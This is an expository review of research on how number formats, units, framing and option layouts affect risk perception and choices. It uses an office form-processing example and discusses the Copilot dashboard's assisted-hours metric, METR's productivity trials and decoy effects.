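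Stone and colleagues tested whether readers of these graphics simply overlook the denominator by printing it in bold red type next to numerator-only icons. This did not change how large the difference seemed. It is only one finding, though a highly credible one, and it suggests that people need to see the unaffected cases drawn rather than given as a number.

All six findings that numerator-only icons strengthen intentions compared with numbers alone come from papers by Stone and various co-authors, who measured how much people would pay for a safer product. The related experiments on perceived size used only fairly rare events. Errors that occur 3 times in 100 are not especially rare, so the effect in the office could be weaker.

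Adding part-to-whole graphics to a pair of numbers generally doesn't change how large the difference seems (moderate evidence, seven findings). But people who see a pair of part-to-whole icon arrays have stronger intentions to act than people who see numbers alone (moderate evidence, eight findings, several of which showed no effect). Bar charts had no clear effect on intentions. Icon arrays therefore seem to affect intentions in some way besides making differences look bigger. They may hold people's attention for longer or make the information seem more important, but the review doesn't establish either.

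### Two rates, or a baseline and an increment

People worried less about a drug's side effects when they read wording like "10 in 100 people get headaches anyway, and the drug adds 3 more" than when they read wording like "10 in 100 people get headaches without the drug, and 13 in 100 with it". They also worried less when icon arrays showed the extra cases separately. The evidence for both findings is moderate and comes from the same two studies by Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues.

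With two rates, readers have to subtract one from the other, and some may blame the drug for all 13 headaches. Showing the 3 extra headaches separately from the other 10 prevents that mistake. If this explanation is right, the second version lowers concern by correcting a misunderstanding rather than by distorting the risk, although a drug company would have its own reasons to prefer it.

The format may make benefits as well as harms look smaller. In one highly credible experiment, people were less willing to take a drug when a single icon array showed the extra people it helped than when a pair of bars showed the rates with and without it. In another experiment, a picture of a football stadium with dots for people did not increase intentions more than the numbers alone did.

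### "1 in X" and percentages

People tend to find "1 in 10" larger and more worrying than "10 in 100" or "10%", possibly because one person in a small group is easy to imagine. Of the 22 findings on this format, 16 showed the effect, a few of them only under certain conditions. In some experiments, adding an icon array to the "1 in X" figure made the chance seem smaller, perhaps because the picture replaced the imagined person.

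The "1 in X" format also makes options harder to compare. In the office, B's error rate is 1 in 50 and C's is about 1 in 33, so C has the higher error rate even though its second number is smaller. The IPDAS standards for patient decision aids recommend avoiding "1 in X" and using the same denominator throughout.

Switching between percentages and rates per 100 usually matters less. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that a single probability seems about equally large in either format. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports a possible exception. Participants rated five levels of risk, written either as percentages or as frequencies. Among the roughly 185 people who saw only the number, frequencies seemed riskier than the equivalent percentages at every level, although format accounted for only about 4.5% of the variation in ratings. In a group that also saw comparison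 figures for different ages, the difference was significant only for the 1% risk. In the two groups that read a description of an individual, it was not significant overall. Format seems to matter more when people have nothing to compare the number with.

Changing the size of the denominator has less predictable effects. In an often-cited pair of experiments by Yamagishi, people's feelings about a risk depended more on the numerator than on the denominator, which psychologists call *denominator neglect*. This implies that "30 errors in 1,000" should seem worse than "3 in 100", but most of the later experiments in the review found no difference, or found one only for rare events.

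### Gains and losses

A doctor can tell a patient that a therapy reduces the chance of death from 10% to 5%, or that it increases the chance of survival from 90% to 95%. More people choose the therapy when they hear about the chance of death. Benda and colleagues grade this evidence as strong, but it consists of three findings, one of which showed no effect in a small sample.

Psychologists usually explain such results by saying that people care more about avoiding a loss than about making an equal gain. Arithmetic may also contribute. Cutting the death rate from 10% to 5% halves it, but the same change raises the survival rate from 90% to 95%, an increase of less than 6%. A reader who thinks in ratios will find the change much larger when it is described in deaths, even if she feels the same about deaths and survivors. In the office example, when the manager moves from B to C, errors rise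 by 50% but accuracy falls from 98% to 97%, a relative drop of about 1%.

Framing also affects how likely a single event seems, most clearly when the event is good. In all 11 findings on positive events, such as a vaccine working, the event seemed more likely when the message gave the chance of success rather than the chance of failure. The evidence for bad outcomes is moderate, as only four of the eight main findings showed that a harm seemed more likely when the message gave the chance that it would happen rather than the chance that it wouldn't.

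The effect can reverse when people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. In an experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people found a risky option more attractive when they read how many patients would survive. In another, people decided whether to move a patient out of special care to make room for someone else. They found keeping the patient there more attractive when the figures described deaths. Benda and colleagues conclude that the direction of the effect depends on whether the certain alternative is good or bad, but both findings come from the same paper and may not reliably predict how people will respond to a new pair of options.

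### Stories and other people's choices

Ubel and colleagues gave people numerical information about two treatments, with or without anecdotes about patients who had received them. Without anecdotes, people tended to choose the treatment with the higher chance of success. Adding anecdotes made them less likely to do so. In a related experiment, anecdotes about one of the two treatments made more people choose it.

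Stories about harm also make the harm seem more likely in three of four findings, and the effect grows with the proportion of stories that describe harm. This suggests that readers treat the stories as a small sample of cases. Three bad experiences out of four look like a 75% risk, even if the stated risk is 5%. If a supplier prints two success stories with C's error rate, the stories may therefore influence readers more than the rate does, even though they don't contradict it.

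Telling people what percentage of others chose an option can also shift their intentions. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues found that such a message influenced people when the percentage was large, but not when it was small. This may not be a presentation effect, because the percentage can be new evidence about the option. If 80% of similar offices chose C after trying all three options, a manager has good reason to take that into account, but she would learn very little from the figure if they chose C because the supplier's website listed it first.

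### Three ways to describe the office's errors

The manager could read about C's extra errors, compared with B's, in any of three forms:

- *"50% more errors."* This should make the difference seem largest and put the most managers off C. The evidence is strong for both perceived size and intention.
- *"3 in 100 against 2 in 100."* This should produce a weaker reaction than the relative figure.
- *"1 more in 100."* If the baseline appears with it ("B makes 2 errors in 100 forms, and C makes 1 more"), this should cause the least concern. It is unclear whether fewer managers would then reject C, because the reviewers could not rank the absolute formats by their effect on intention. It is also unclear how people react to the increment without the baseline.

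These predictions involve some guesswork, because most of the experiments on relative differences described the benefits of a treatment. The office example describes a harm, and a few clerical errors are less frightening than a disease.

The earlier cost formulas show which managers a change of wording could sway. At $45 an hour, C is the cheapest option if an error costs less than $25, and B is the cheapest if it costs more. A manager who uses that hourly rate and initially puts the cost of an error at $20 would switch from C to B if "50% more errors" made each error seem just over a quarter more costly. A manager who values an hour at $60 would not switch until an error seemed to cost more than $75. The same wording could therefore worry both managers equally but change only one decision. This may be one reason effects on perception are easier to detect than effects on choice.

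### When people see benefits and harms together

The manager has to weigh the extra errors against the time saved, as a patient weighs side effects against a cure. The Making Numbers Meaningful reviewers call this a *synthesis task* and cover it in a separate paper, *How Synthesis Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format* (Benda, Sharma and colleagues, 2025). The papers on single probabilities and differences also include several experiments that showed people benefits and harms together, and some of the results differ from those of experiments that showed one risk at a time.

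In one highly credible experiment, people read pairs of rates for a drug's risks and benefits, with the difference between each pair already calculated. The drug seemed least effective when they saw only a table of numbers, and most effective when they also saw an icon array for each harm and benefit. But when there is only a single difference to show, adding icon arrays usually doesn't change how large it seems.

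The order of the information also matters. Ubel and colleagues found that people thought side effects were more likely, and worried more about them, when they read about the benefits first. When the researchers added the chances of unrelated events, order no longer affected concern, much as comparison information reduced the effect of format in the COVID-19 experiment.

Framing both the harms and the benefits as gains or as losses did not measurably change how likely people thought the disease was. A drawing of a balance beam, meant to illustrate weighing risks against benefits, did not measurably change how people felt about the probabilities.

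All these results concern how effective, likely or worrying something seemed. They don't show whether people weighed benefits and harms according to their own values. Nor do they cover the common sales technique of describing benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute terms. For example, a brochure could call C "three times as fast" as the present method "with just 1 more error in 100". The separate findings suggest that this would favour C by making the benefit seem larger and the harm seem smaller.

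### Do these effects carry over to behaviour?

A display can change how people see a risk without changing what they would advise, as in the comparison of icons and written frequencies in *Too Worried to Judge*. These are the average ratings from about 140 people who read about breast cancer and high blood pressure.

| Average rating | Icons | Written frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, breast cancer | 3.04 | 4.07 |
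| Difficulty, high blood pressure | 2.89 | 3.65 |
| Judged probability, breast cancer | 3.89 | 4.39 |
| Judged probability, high blood pressure | 5.20 | 4.86 |
| Recommendation, breast cancer | 7.35 | 7.34 |
| Recommendation, high blood pressure | 5.83 | 5.38 |

The icons widened the gap between the two judged probabilities from 0.47 to 1.31 points but had no significant effect on people's recommendations.

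Because so few studies track behaviour, Benda and colleagues group it with intention, citing theories of health behaviour in which the two are correlated. But most experiments that did record behaviour found no effect. Adarkwah and colleagues found that the type of graphic did not affect whether patients were keeping to their medication or lifestyle changes three months later. Schwartz and colleagues found that people were equally likely to have bowel cancer screening within six months whether they had read numbers or words such as "reduced risk".

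These results come from comparing one type of graphic with another, or numbers with words, and those choices of format have little effect on intentions either. Relative differences and numerator-only graphics do change intentions, so they might still affect behaviour. To find out, researchers would need to test those formats and follow people for months.

In *Let's Gamble* (Bancilhon, Liu and Ottley, 2020), participants repeatedly chose between entering a lottery and taking a guaranteed sum, and their choices affected the bonus they were paid. They saw the chance of winning in one of five common chart designs. They were more likely to gamble when the chart showed the chance as part of a circle or triangle, with its area in proportion to the probability. With icon arrays, their choices tended to be closer to those that would maximise their earnings. These differences may arise partly because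 areas are hard to judge by eye. Participants decided immediately and for small sums, so the experiment is better evidence about quick purchases on a screen than about decisions that take weeks.

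## How do units change judgements of cost and time saved?

Speeds can mislead people much as relative differences do, because a speed doesn't show how long the work will take. In the office example, moving from A to B saves 40 hours a year, and so does moving from B to C. But the second move looks three times as large when judged by speed, because it adds 15 forms per hour and the first adds 5. People tend to underestimate the time they save by speeding up from a low speed and to overestimate it when they start from a high one. Psychologists call this the *time-saving bias*.

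### From speed to time

If *D* is the amount of work, *V*1 the old speed and *V*2 the new speed, the time saved is

*t* = *D*(1/*V*1 − 1/*V*2)

For the office's 1,200 forms, this gives

- A to B: 1,200 × (1/10 − 1/15) = 120 − 80 = 40 hours
- B to C: 1,200 × (1/15 − 1/30) = 80 − 40 = 40 hours

Each extra form per hour saves less time than the one before. Going from 10 to 11 forms an hour saves almost 11 hours a year, while going from 29 to 30 saves less than an hour and a half. C takes only 40 hours a year, so a faster option could save at most another 40.

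Since 1970, the psychologist Ola Svenson has studied how people misjudge the time saved by increases in speed. *Pace yourself* (Peer and Gamliel, 2013) describes an experiment in which he asked people which of two improvements to a production line would save more time. People preferred raising output from 50 to 120 units an hour over raising it from 30 to 60. For a batch of 1,200 units, the first improvement saves 14 hours and the second saves 20. In another of his experiments, people preferred a road scheme that raised the average speed from 70 to 110 kilometres per hour over one that raised it from 30 to 40. Over 10 km, the first scheme saves about three minutes and the second about five.

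### What people seem to calculate instead

Researchers have proposed two rules of thumb that would produce these choices. People divide the increase in speed by the new speed in the *proportion heuristic*, and by the old speed in the *linear heuristic*.

| | A to B | B to C |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved | 40 | 40 |
| Proportion heuristic | 5/15 = 0.33 | 15/30 = 0.50 |
| Linear heuristic | 5/10 = 0.50 | 15/15 = 1.00 |

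A manager using the proportion heuristic would think the second step saves 1.5 times as much as the first, and a manager using the linear heuristic would think it saves twice as much.

The proportion heuristic is nearly right, because it gives the share of the original time that a change saves. B cuts A's 120 hours by a third, and C cuts B's 80 hours by half. People who use the heuristic forget that both changes save the same 40 hours.

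It is less clear that people follow either heuristic. Peer and Gamliel asked drivers how much time they would save by speeding up from 20 miles per hour (mph). Among drivers with an ordinary speedometer, 30% of answers fitted the linear heuristic, 4% fitted the proportion heuristic and 20% were correct. The other 46% fitted neither heuristic nor the correct formula. When the starting speed was 50 mph, 73% fitted none of the three.

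*Exploring the time-saving bias* (Peer, 2010) reports a result that neither rule was designed to explain. Peer asked 79 drivers how far a car would travel in half an hour at various speeds. Distance rises in a straight line with speed, so there is no curve to misjudge, but the drivers still underestimated the distances by 17% on average. They thought a car that sped up from 40 to 60 kph would cover about 25 km, when it would cover 30. Perhaps people start from the figure for the original speed and don't adjust it enough. When asked about time saved, people underestimated it for a truck, a tractor and a train, but overestimated it for a cheetah running 100 metres.

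### Printing minutes beside miles per hour

If the trouble comes from converting speeds into times, a designer can do the conversion in advance. Peer and Gamliel tested a speedometer that showed a *pace*, the number of minutes needed to drive 10 miles, next to some of the speeds. For example, it showed 20 minutes beside 30 mph and 15 minutes beside 40 mph. They randomly assigned people to see this display or an ordinary speedometer. The third study tested Israeli students and used kilometres.

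| Percentage of answers correct | Speed only | Speed and pace |
|---|---|---|
| *Study 1 (91 people)* | | |
| Length of a 10-mile trip | 79% | 86% |
| Length of a 30-mile trip | 60% | 60% |
| Time saved from 20 mph | 24% | 42.5% |
| Time saved from 50 mph | 14% | 28% |
| Time lost by slowing from 60 mph | 20% | 34% |
| *Study 2 (68 people)* | | |
| Speed needed to cover 10 miles in a given time | 49% | 80% |
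| Speed needed to cover 30 miles in a given time | 20% | 39% |
| *Study 3 (112 people)* | | |
| Time saved from 40 kph | 25% | 43% |
| Time saved from 100 kph | 54% | 74% |

The pace display helped with nearly every task, and the improvement appeared in two countries and two systems of measurement. But most answers about time saved in Study 1 were still wrong. The trips in those questions were 20 miles long, so people had to subtract one pace from another and then double the result.

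A helpful figure can cause a new mistake. For the 30-mile trip, nine people in the pace group gave answers that were right for 10 miles, apparently because they read the printed minutes and didn't multiply by three. In Study 3, where the students estimated a 30-km trip, 78% of the pace group answered correctly, compared with 64% of the speed group.

Peer and Gamliel also excluded people who gave impossible answers, such as a longer travel time at a higher speed. They removed 13% to 28% of participants in each study, in similar proportions from the two groups. The comparison is probably still fair, but it leaves out some of the people who found the questions hardest, whom a designer might most want to help.

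In the office example, the pace figures are 6 minutes per form for A, 4 for B and 2 for C, which makes it easy to see that going from A to B saves as much time per form as going from B to C. The manager would still have to multiply by 1,200 to find the yearly saving, so the "hours per year" row in the original table is better for her purpose because it gives the time for her actual workload.

### Does experience correct the bias?

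Most of these experiments used written questions. *The time-saving bias* (Eriksson, Svenson and Eriksson, 2013) used a driving simulator to test whether people do better when they can feel how long a trip takes. Each of 12 people drove a stretch of road at a set speed, then drove it again with instructions to arrive exactly three minutes sooner. They could see their speed but had no information about time or distance.

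When twelve drivers tried to gain three minutes by speeding up from 30 kph, they averaged 46 kph, although 36 would have been enough. They gained 6.1 minutes but believed they had gained 3.6. When they sped up from 100 kph, they averaged 114 kph but needed 121. They gained 2.2 minutes but believed they had gained 3.3. The drivers judged their average speed quite accurately, so misreading the speed doesn't explain the error. The group was small, but both differences from three minutes were statistically significant and matched the written answers.

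Years of professional driving may make people somewhat better at estimating the time saved by going faster. In a study by Peer and Solomon (2012), *Professionally biased*, a researcher took taxis in Jerusalem and asked 30 drivers how much time they would save on the current trip by going faster. Thirty other motorists answered the same questions on paper about a similar trip. On a measure where 1 means an accurate estimate, the taxi drivers scored 2.4 and the others 5.1, so both groups overestimated the saving. The different settings may account for part of the gap.

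The measure also used each driver's own guess of the average speed as the starting point. The taxi drivers guessed about 69 kph, but the taxis averaged about 30 kph. From 30 kph, going 10 kph faster would have saved around three minutes, twice what they estimated. Their estimates were therefore too high for the speed they guessed but too low for the speed they were driving.

People can also misjudge average speeds. If the office sent half its forms through A at 10 an hour and half through C at 30, the manager might expect an average of 20 an hour. But the work would take 60 hours on A and 20 on C. That is 80 hours in total, or 15 forms an hour, which is no faster than B. Stockholm University's *Mental models of driving and speed*, a summary of Svenson's research project, reports that people give high speeds too much weight when they judge averages. It also reports that a speedometer showing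 minutes per kilometre weakened or eliminated the time-saving bias.

### The miles-per-gallon illusion

Fuel efficiency has the same mathematics as speed. In 2008 Richard Larrick and Jack Soll of Duke University showed that people judge a car's fuel use as though it fell in a straight line as miles per gallon (mpg) rise, an error they called the *MPG illusion*. The environmental news site Grist describes one of their questions, in which a town can replace 100 vehicles that get 15 mpg with vehicles that get 19, or 100 that get 34 mpg with vehicles that get 44. Most people chose the second plan. If each vehicle drives 10,000 miles, the first plan saves 14,035 gallons and the second saves 6,684.

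Duke Today (2008) reports that people judged fuel savings correctly when they saw gallons per 100 miles rather than miles per gallon. Going from 18 to 28 mpg cuts fuel use from about 5.5 to 3.6 gallons per 100 miles, while going from 34 to 50 mpg cuts it from about 3 to 2. The first change saves about twice as much fuel, although the second adds more miles per gallon. US fuel economy labels now include both measures.

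A comparison table should put the quantity readers want to save, such as time, fuel or money, on top of the fraction, so that equal differences in the table are equal savings. Miles per gallon is still useful to a driver who wants to know how far she can go on her last gallon, as forms per hour is to a manager who wants to know how much she can get done in a free hour.

### Cost per form, per year and over a lifetime

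Converting speed into pace corrects a mistake, but most changes in the unit of cost just multiply every option's figure by the same number. Option C costs $3,000 a year, which is $2.50 a form or $12 per working day, and B costs half as much in each unit. Comparing the two by subtraction or division therefore leads to the same conclusion in any of these units, but the size of the numbers can still affect how much the cost seems to matter.

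In the 1990s the marketing researcher John Gourville found that people were more willing to agree to a payment when they read it as a small daily amount rather than a yearly total. He suggested that a small daily price makes people think of routine purchases such as coffee, while a yearly price makes them think of large bills. If he is right, "$2.50 a form" should make C's cost seem minor, and "$3,000 a year" should make it seem like an expense to budget for.

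Larger scales can also make people care more about savings. In *Metric and Scale Design as Choice Architecture Tools* (2014), Adrian Camilleri and Larrick gave people the fuel consumption or fuel cost of cars over 100, 15,000 or 100,000 miles. People were most likely to prefer the efficient car when they saw the cost over 100,000 miles. This happened whether or not the fuel savings covered the car's higher price, so the format sometimes moved people towards cars that would cost them more overall.

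A designer can also show the same attribute in several units. For example, a car's miles per gallon, yearly fuel cost and greenhouse gas emissions all follow from its fuel consumption. *Translated Attributes as Choice Architecture* (Ungemach et al., 2018) found that adding these "translated attributes" made people with environmental concerns more likely to choose the efficient car, even though they could have worked out the new figures from the old ones. The emissions figure reminded them of something they cared about and showed them which car was better for it.

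This can help people act on their values, but it can also make one advantage look like several. A supplier could list C's forms per hour, minutes per form, hours per year and working days saved in separate rows, and give errors only one row. C would look better in four rows and worse in one, although the table would cover only two things, speed and errors. The original office table avoids this problem by giving speed and errors two rows each.

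Mixing the units of costs and benefits is probably more misleading. "Saves 80 hours a year for only $2.50 a form" is true of C compared with A, but it pairs a yearly benefit with a cost per form. On the same basis, C saves 80 hours a year for $3,000 a year, or 4 minutes a form for $2.50 a form. Both work out to $37.50 per hour saved.

The choice is harder when one option has an upfront price. Suppose the supplier, which rents out C for $3,000 a year, will also sell it for $9,000, with upkeep of $600 a year. A manager who looks only at the first payment would rent, because the purchase price is three times the yearly rent. Over five years, buying is cheaper, at $12,000 compared with $15,000 for renting. Over three years, renting is cheaper, at $9,000 compared with $10,800 for buying. The two cost the same after three years and nine months, ignoring interest. A "lifetime cost" row saves the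 manager some arithmetic, but whoever prepares it has to choose the length of the lifetime, which in this case determines which option looks cheaper. Printing the break-even time would be more useful, because the manager could then judge whether the office will keep the machine that long.

### How a vendor calculates the hours an AI tool saves

Many businesses now see time savings on dashboards supplied by the company that sells them the tool. One example is the dashboard for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for email, documents and meetings. It includes a figure for "Copilot assisted hours", and Microsoft publishes the method behind it:

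- *Meetings.* If an employee uses Copilot to summarise or recap a meeting, Microsoft counts the length of the part summarised, or the whole meeting for a recap.
- *Searches and summaries.* Microsoft counts 6 minutes for each action, including each prompt in Copilot Chat's work mode. In a study of 163 workers, people with Copilot found information 6 minutes faster.
- *Writing and other creation.* Microsoft counts 6 minutes for each action, such as drafting an email or rewriting a paragraph. In a study of 147 workers, people with Copilot wrote a blog post 6 minutes faster.

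The dashboard then multiplies the total by $72 an hour to estimate its value. Suppose in one week an employee opens recaps of three one-hour meetings, sends 20 chat prompts and drafts 10 emails. Microsoft would count 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 hours, worth $432.

Three of the six hours come from the meetings, and Microsoft cites no study for that part of the calculation. If the employee skipped the meetings and read the recaps instead, she would have saved most of those three hours. But the total would still be six hours if she attended all three meetings and opened the recaps afterwards to check a date.

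Because the formula counts every prompt as 6 minutes saved, an employee who gets a good answer from one prompt adds 6 minutes to the total, while one who needs five prompts to fix a bad answer adds 30. Drafting a two-line email counts as much as drafting a blog post. The formula also contains only positive numbers, so the total would rise even if a team spent longer correcting Copilot's drafts than it would have spent writing them.

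Microsoft acknowledges much of this uncertainty, calling the factors "broad approximations" and saying that creation is especially hard to reduce to one number. In its guide to a related report, it warns that Copilot is unlikely to be the only cause of changes in how employees work. The metric's name refers to hours "assisted" rather than saved, but Microsoft's explanation says that employees can reinvest their "time savings". A manager who sees the total beside a dollar value will probably read it as time saved.

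The number of assisted hours can also change when the work itself has not. In June 2025 Microsoft began counting recapped meetings, and told customers in its *Copilot Dashboard* notice that their assisted hours would rise, including for earlier months. Faults in the calculation made the hours too low between September and early November 2025. A separate fault in counting email drafts and summaries lowered them from June 2025 to February 2026. A manager comparing months on a chart could easily have mistaken any of these changes for a change in her staff's productivity.

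She can replace the $72 with her own hourly rate, as the office example requires. At $45 an hour, the six hours are worth $270 rather than $432. But the new rate isn't saved, so she has to enter it again every time she opens the dashboard. In a September roadmap entry, Microsoft (2026) described plans to show estimated assisted hours for AI agents too. Agents carry out several steps of a task by themselves, so it may be even harder to say how long an employee would have taken, or whether anyone would have done the work.

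Surveys avoid the fixed 6 minutes, but units affect how people judge their results, just as they do with prices. The technology news site The Decoder reports a Microsoft survey in which Copilot users said they saved an average of 14 minutes a day, "or nearly five hours per month". Fourteen minutes is about 3% of an eight-hour day. Most readers would probably find five hours more impressive than 3%, although both describe the reported saving equally well.

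A controlled experiment can provide a better baseline. Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* describes a six-month trial in 66 firms that gave 7,137 workers access to Copilot at random. In the second half of the trial, people who used it spent about two fewer hours a week on email, or 17% less. Averaged over everyone who had access, the reduction was 1.4 hours. The researchers found no clear change in the number of tasks completed. This is a second-hand summary, but the design it describes, unlike Microsoft's formula, can show time lost as well as time saved.

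### When developers felt faster but took longer

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested how well people can judge the time saved by a tool they use. They recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. The tasks took about two hours on average. For each one, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI.

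| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut the time to 80 minutes, but the measured result implies 119. The measurements came from times the developers reported for each task, so their own reports showed a slowdown even though they believed overall that AI had made them faster. To judge the effect of AI, they had to imagine how long each task would have taken without it, as people also must when a survey asks how many hours they saved.

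The measured slowdown has a wide confidence interval, from 2% to 39%, and comes from a particular group of developers. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, the projects had strict quality standards, and fewer than half of the developers had used the main AI tool before. Becker and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show that AI is unhelpful in other settings or that later tools would also slow people down.

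The tools have improved a great deal since then, and a second trial gave different results. In February, METR (2026) reported data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, collected from August 2025 onwards. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both results are consistent with no effect, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than these estimates.

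The main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where people expected AI to help most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people. Other developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken. METR considers the results very weak evidence about the size of the gain.

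In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers that measured speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR had expected a gap because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but if she would never have spent a week on it, AI hasn't saved her a week. A vendor that counts minutes for every action still counts the whole difference as time saved.

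Even the value figures may be too high. Seven people said in at least two answers that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 10 or more. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR suspects that this knowledge made their estimates more accurate, but they may also have overcorrected or done different work.

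The time-saving bias applies to these multiples too. A tool that makes someone 3 times as fast cuts a 100-minute task to 33 minutes, saving 67 minutes. One that makes her 10 times as fast cuts it to 10 minutes, saving only 23 more. A buyer comparing tools advertised as "3x" and "10x" would do better to ask how many minutes the task takes with each.

To get a more reliable answer than the dashboard or the survey gives, the manager could randomly assign a few hundred forms to the old and new methods and time both, including the time staff spend correcting errors. The forms arrive whether or not anyone likes the new method, so staff can't hold back the ones they would rather do with AI.

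## How do the selection, order and layout of options change the choice?

Even when every figure is in a sensible unit, the designer of a comparison page still has to decide which options and attributes to include, what to put first, what to highlight, whether to preselect an option and whether to combine everything into a single score. An extra option gives people something else to compare the others with, a bright colour draws their attention, and a preselected option takes effect if they do nothing.

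### Which options appear

Suppose the supplier adds option D to the office table. Like C, it takes 40 hours and costs $3,000 a year, but it makes 6 errors per 100 forms instead of 3, so nobody should choose it. Adding D gives the manager no reason to change her mind about B and C, but in many experiments an option like D (a *decoy*) draws people towards the option that clearly beats it (the *target*). Psychologists call this the *attraction effect*.

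There are two main explanations. People who find B and C hard to compare may choose C because they can easily justify it as better than D. The decoy, D, may also change how big the differences look. C's error rate of 3 is the worst on the page when the rates run from 2 to 3, but it looks close to the best when D extends the range to 6.

In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) questioned whether the attraction effect matters outside the laboratory. They found no effect in any of 19 experiments with options that people could taste, see or recognise, such as drinks, films and apartments with a photograph of the view. They also failed to reproduce any of the five earlier studies they knew of that had found the effect with realistic options.

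Experiments with gambles suggest that a decoy's effect depends on how the chances are shown. In one, 507 people could choose a 73% chance of winning $197 or a 28% chance of winning $516, and some also saw a decoy, a 23% chance of winning $507. When the chances appeared as numbers, the decoy doubled the share choosing the $516 gamble, from 14% to 28%. When they appeared as shaded parts of a wheel, the share was 24% without the decoy and 26% with it. A second experiment, with 791 people and smaller prizes, had similar results.

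Charts don't always stop decoys from influencing people's choices. In *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization*, Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic (2017) asked 305 people to choose between gyms that differed in cleanliness and variety of equipment.

| Change in the target's share when a decoy appeared | Table | Scatterplot |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy near the cleaner gym | −6 points | +18 points |
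| Decoy near the gym with more variety | +20 points | +3 points |

Only the two large increases were statistically significant. In a second experiment, 73 people made 20 choices, each from a scatterplot of about 20 lottery tickets, and could win real money. In each plot, two tickets were worth considering and the rest were inferior. When Dimara and colleagues moved the cluster of inferior tickets from one good ticket to the other, choices shifted by 15 percentage points towards the ticket now near the cluster (confidence interval 10 to 22). They had excluded the roughly one in four participants who always chose the safest ticket, so the average effect across all participants would be smaller. An earlier experiment with a different design had been inconclusive.

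The wheels and the scatterplots may have had different effects because a scatterplot puts every option on the same two axes, which makes it easy to see that one is better than another, while each wheel was shown separately with its prize printed underneath. If this is right, a decoy works when people can easily see that it is worse than another option, whether the options are shown as numbers or dots.

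The product also seems to matter. In *Impacts of Visualizations on Decoy Effects* (2021), 64.8% of people chose the target with a decoy and 53.8% without one, but the effect appeared only for video streaming, magazines and coffee gift cards, not for phone plans. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (2025) found a similar bias in a large set of British wine purchases. Buyers favoured wines that were both better and cheaper than others on offer, and the preference grew with the share of other wines for which this was true. Frequent wine buyers were much less biased. These are purchase records rather than an experiment, and a wine that is better and cheaper than most others is often good value, so some of the preference may not be bias.

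*Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* (2025) reports that a decoy influenced choices in proportion to how well beating another option predicted a good outcome. People may therefore be relying on a cue that usually serves them well, but a seller can exploit it by adding an option that nobody is meant to buy.

A designer could hide every option that another one beats, but only if the table covers everything the manager cares about. If D runs silently and the table has no row for noise, hiding D removes an option she might prefer. In *Mitigating the Attraction Effect with Visualizations*, Dimara, Bailly and colleagues instead highlighted the superior options in a scatterplot, which weakened the bias but did not eliminate it.

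Shorter lists can also help people learn. *Numeracy and the Affordable Care Act* (Peters, Meilleur and Tompkins, 2014) describes an experiment on an online tool for breast cancer treatment. The tool normally showed four options, although only two were appropriate for most women. People learned more when they saw only those two.

### Which attributes appear, and whether people can judge them

In the 1990s the psychologist Christopher Hsee argued that people give too little weight to an attribute if they can't tell whether its value is good or bad. He called the ease of judging an attribute its *evaluability*. In his best-known example, people who saw only one second-hand dictionary offered more for one with 10,000 entries in perfect condition than for one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but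 few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they have another dictionary to compare it with.

Putting the office's options side by side solves part of this problem, because the manager can see that 2 errors per 100 is better than 3. She may still not know whether either rate is normal for this kind of work, but she knows what $3,000 is worth. Peters and colleagues suggest that this difference in familiarity is why people choosing health care may give more weight to price than to measures of quality.

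Labels such as "good" and "poor" make a number easier to judge. Medical Xpress (2009) reports four studies in which people chose between invented hospitals and insurance plans. When the quality scores had labels, 54% of people chose a higher-quality insurance plan, compared with 39% when the same scores had none. In the same line of research, labels also made less numerate people rely less on their mood, which had nothing to do with the hospitals.

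People in these experiments gave more weight to quality and less to cost. This is an improvement if they had been ignoring quality because they could not interpret the scores, but a family with little money may have had sound reasons to choose the cheaper plan. Whoever writes the labels also decides which scores count as "fair" and which as "good". If the supplier labels C's error rate "good" but gives its price only as a number, the manager will probably pay more attention to the errors and find them less worrying.

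Removing attributes can also help. In *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers*, Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2007) tested several ways of simplifying a comparison of hospitals. The participants were 303 working-age adults (Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2006, conference abstract).

- *Fewer attributes.* When the page left out details unrelated to quality of care, such as the number of general beds, people understood the important figures better and more often chose a higher-quality hospital.
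- *Symbols for one attribute.* People also made better choices when symbols marked only the more important quality measure than when symbols marked every measure.
- *Higher means better.* "Nurses per 100 patients" led to better understanding and better choices than "patients per nurse", where a lower number is better.

The benefits were greatest for people with low numeracy. However, the researchers decided in advance which attributes were important and counted choosing a higher-quality hospital as success. Someone who has to travel by bus might need a row that the designer considers unnecessary.

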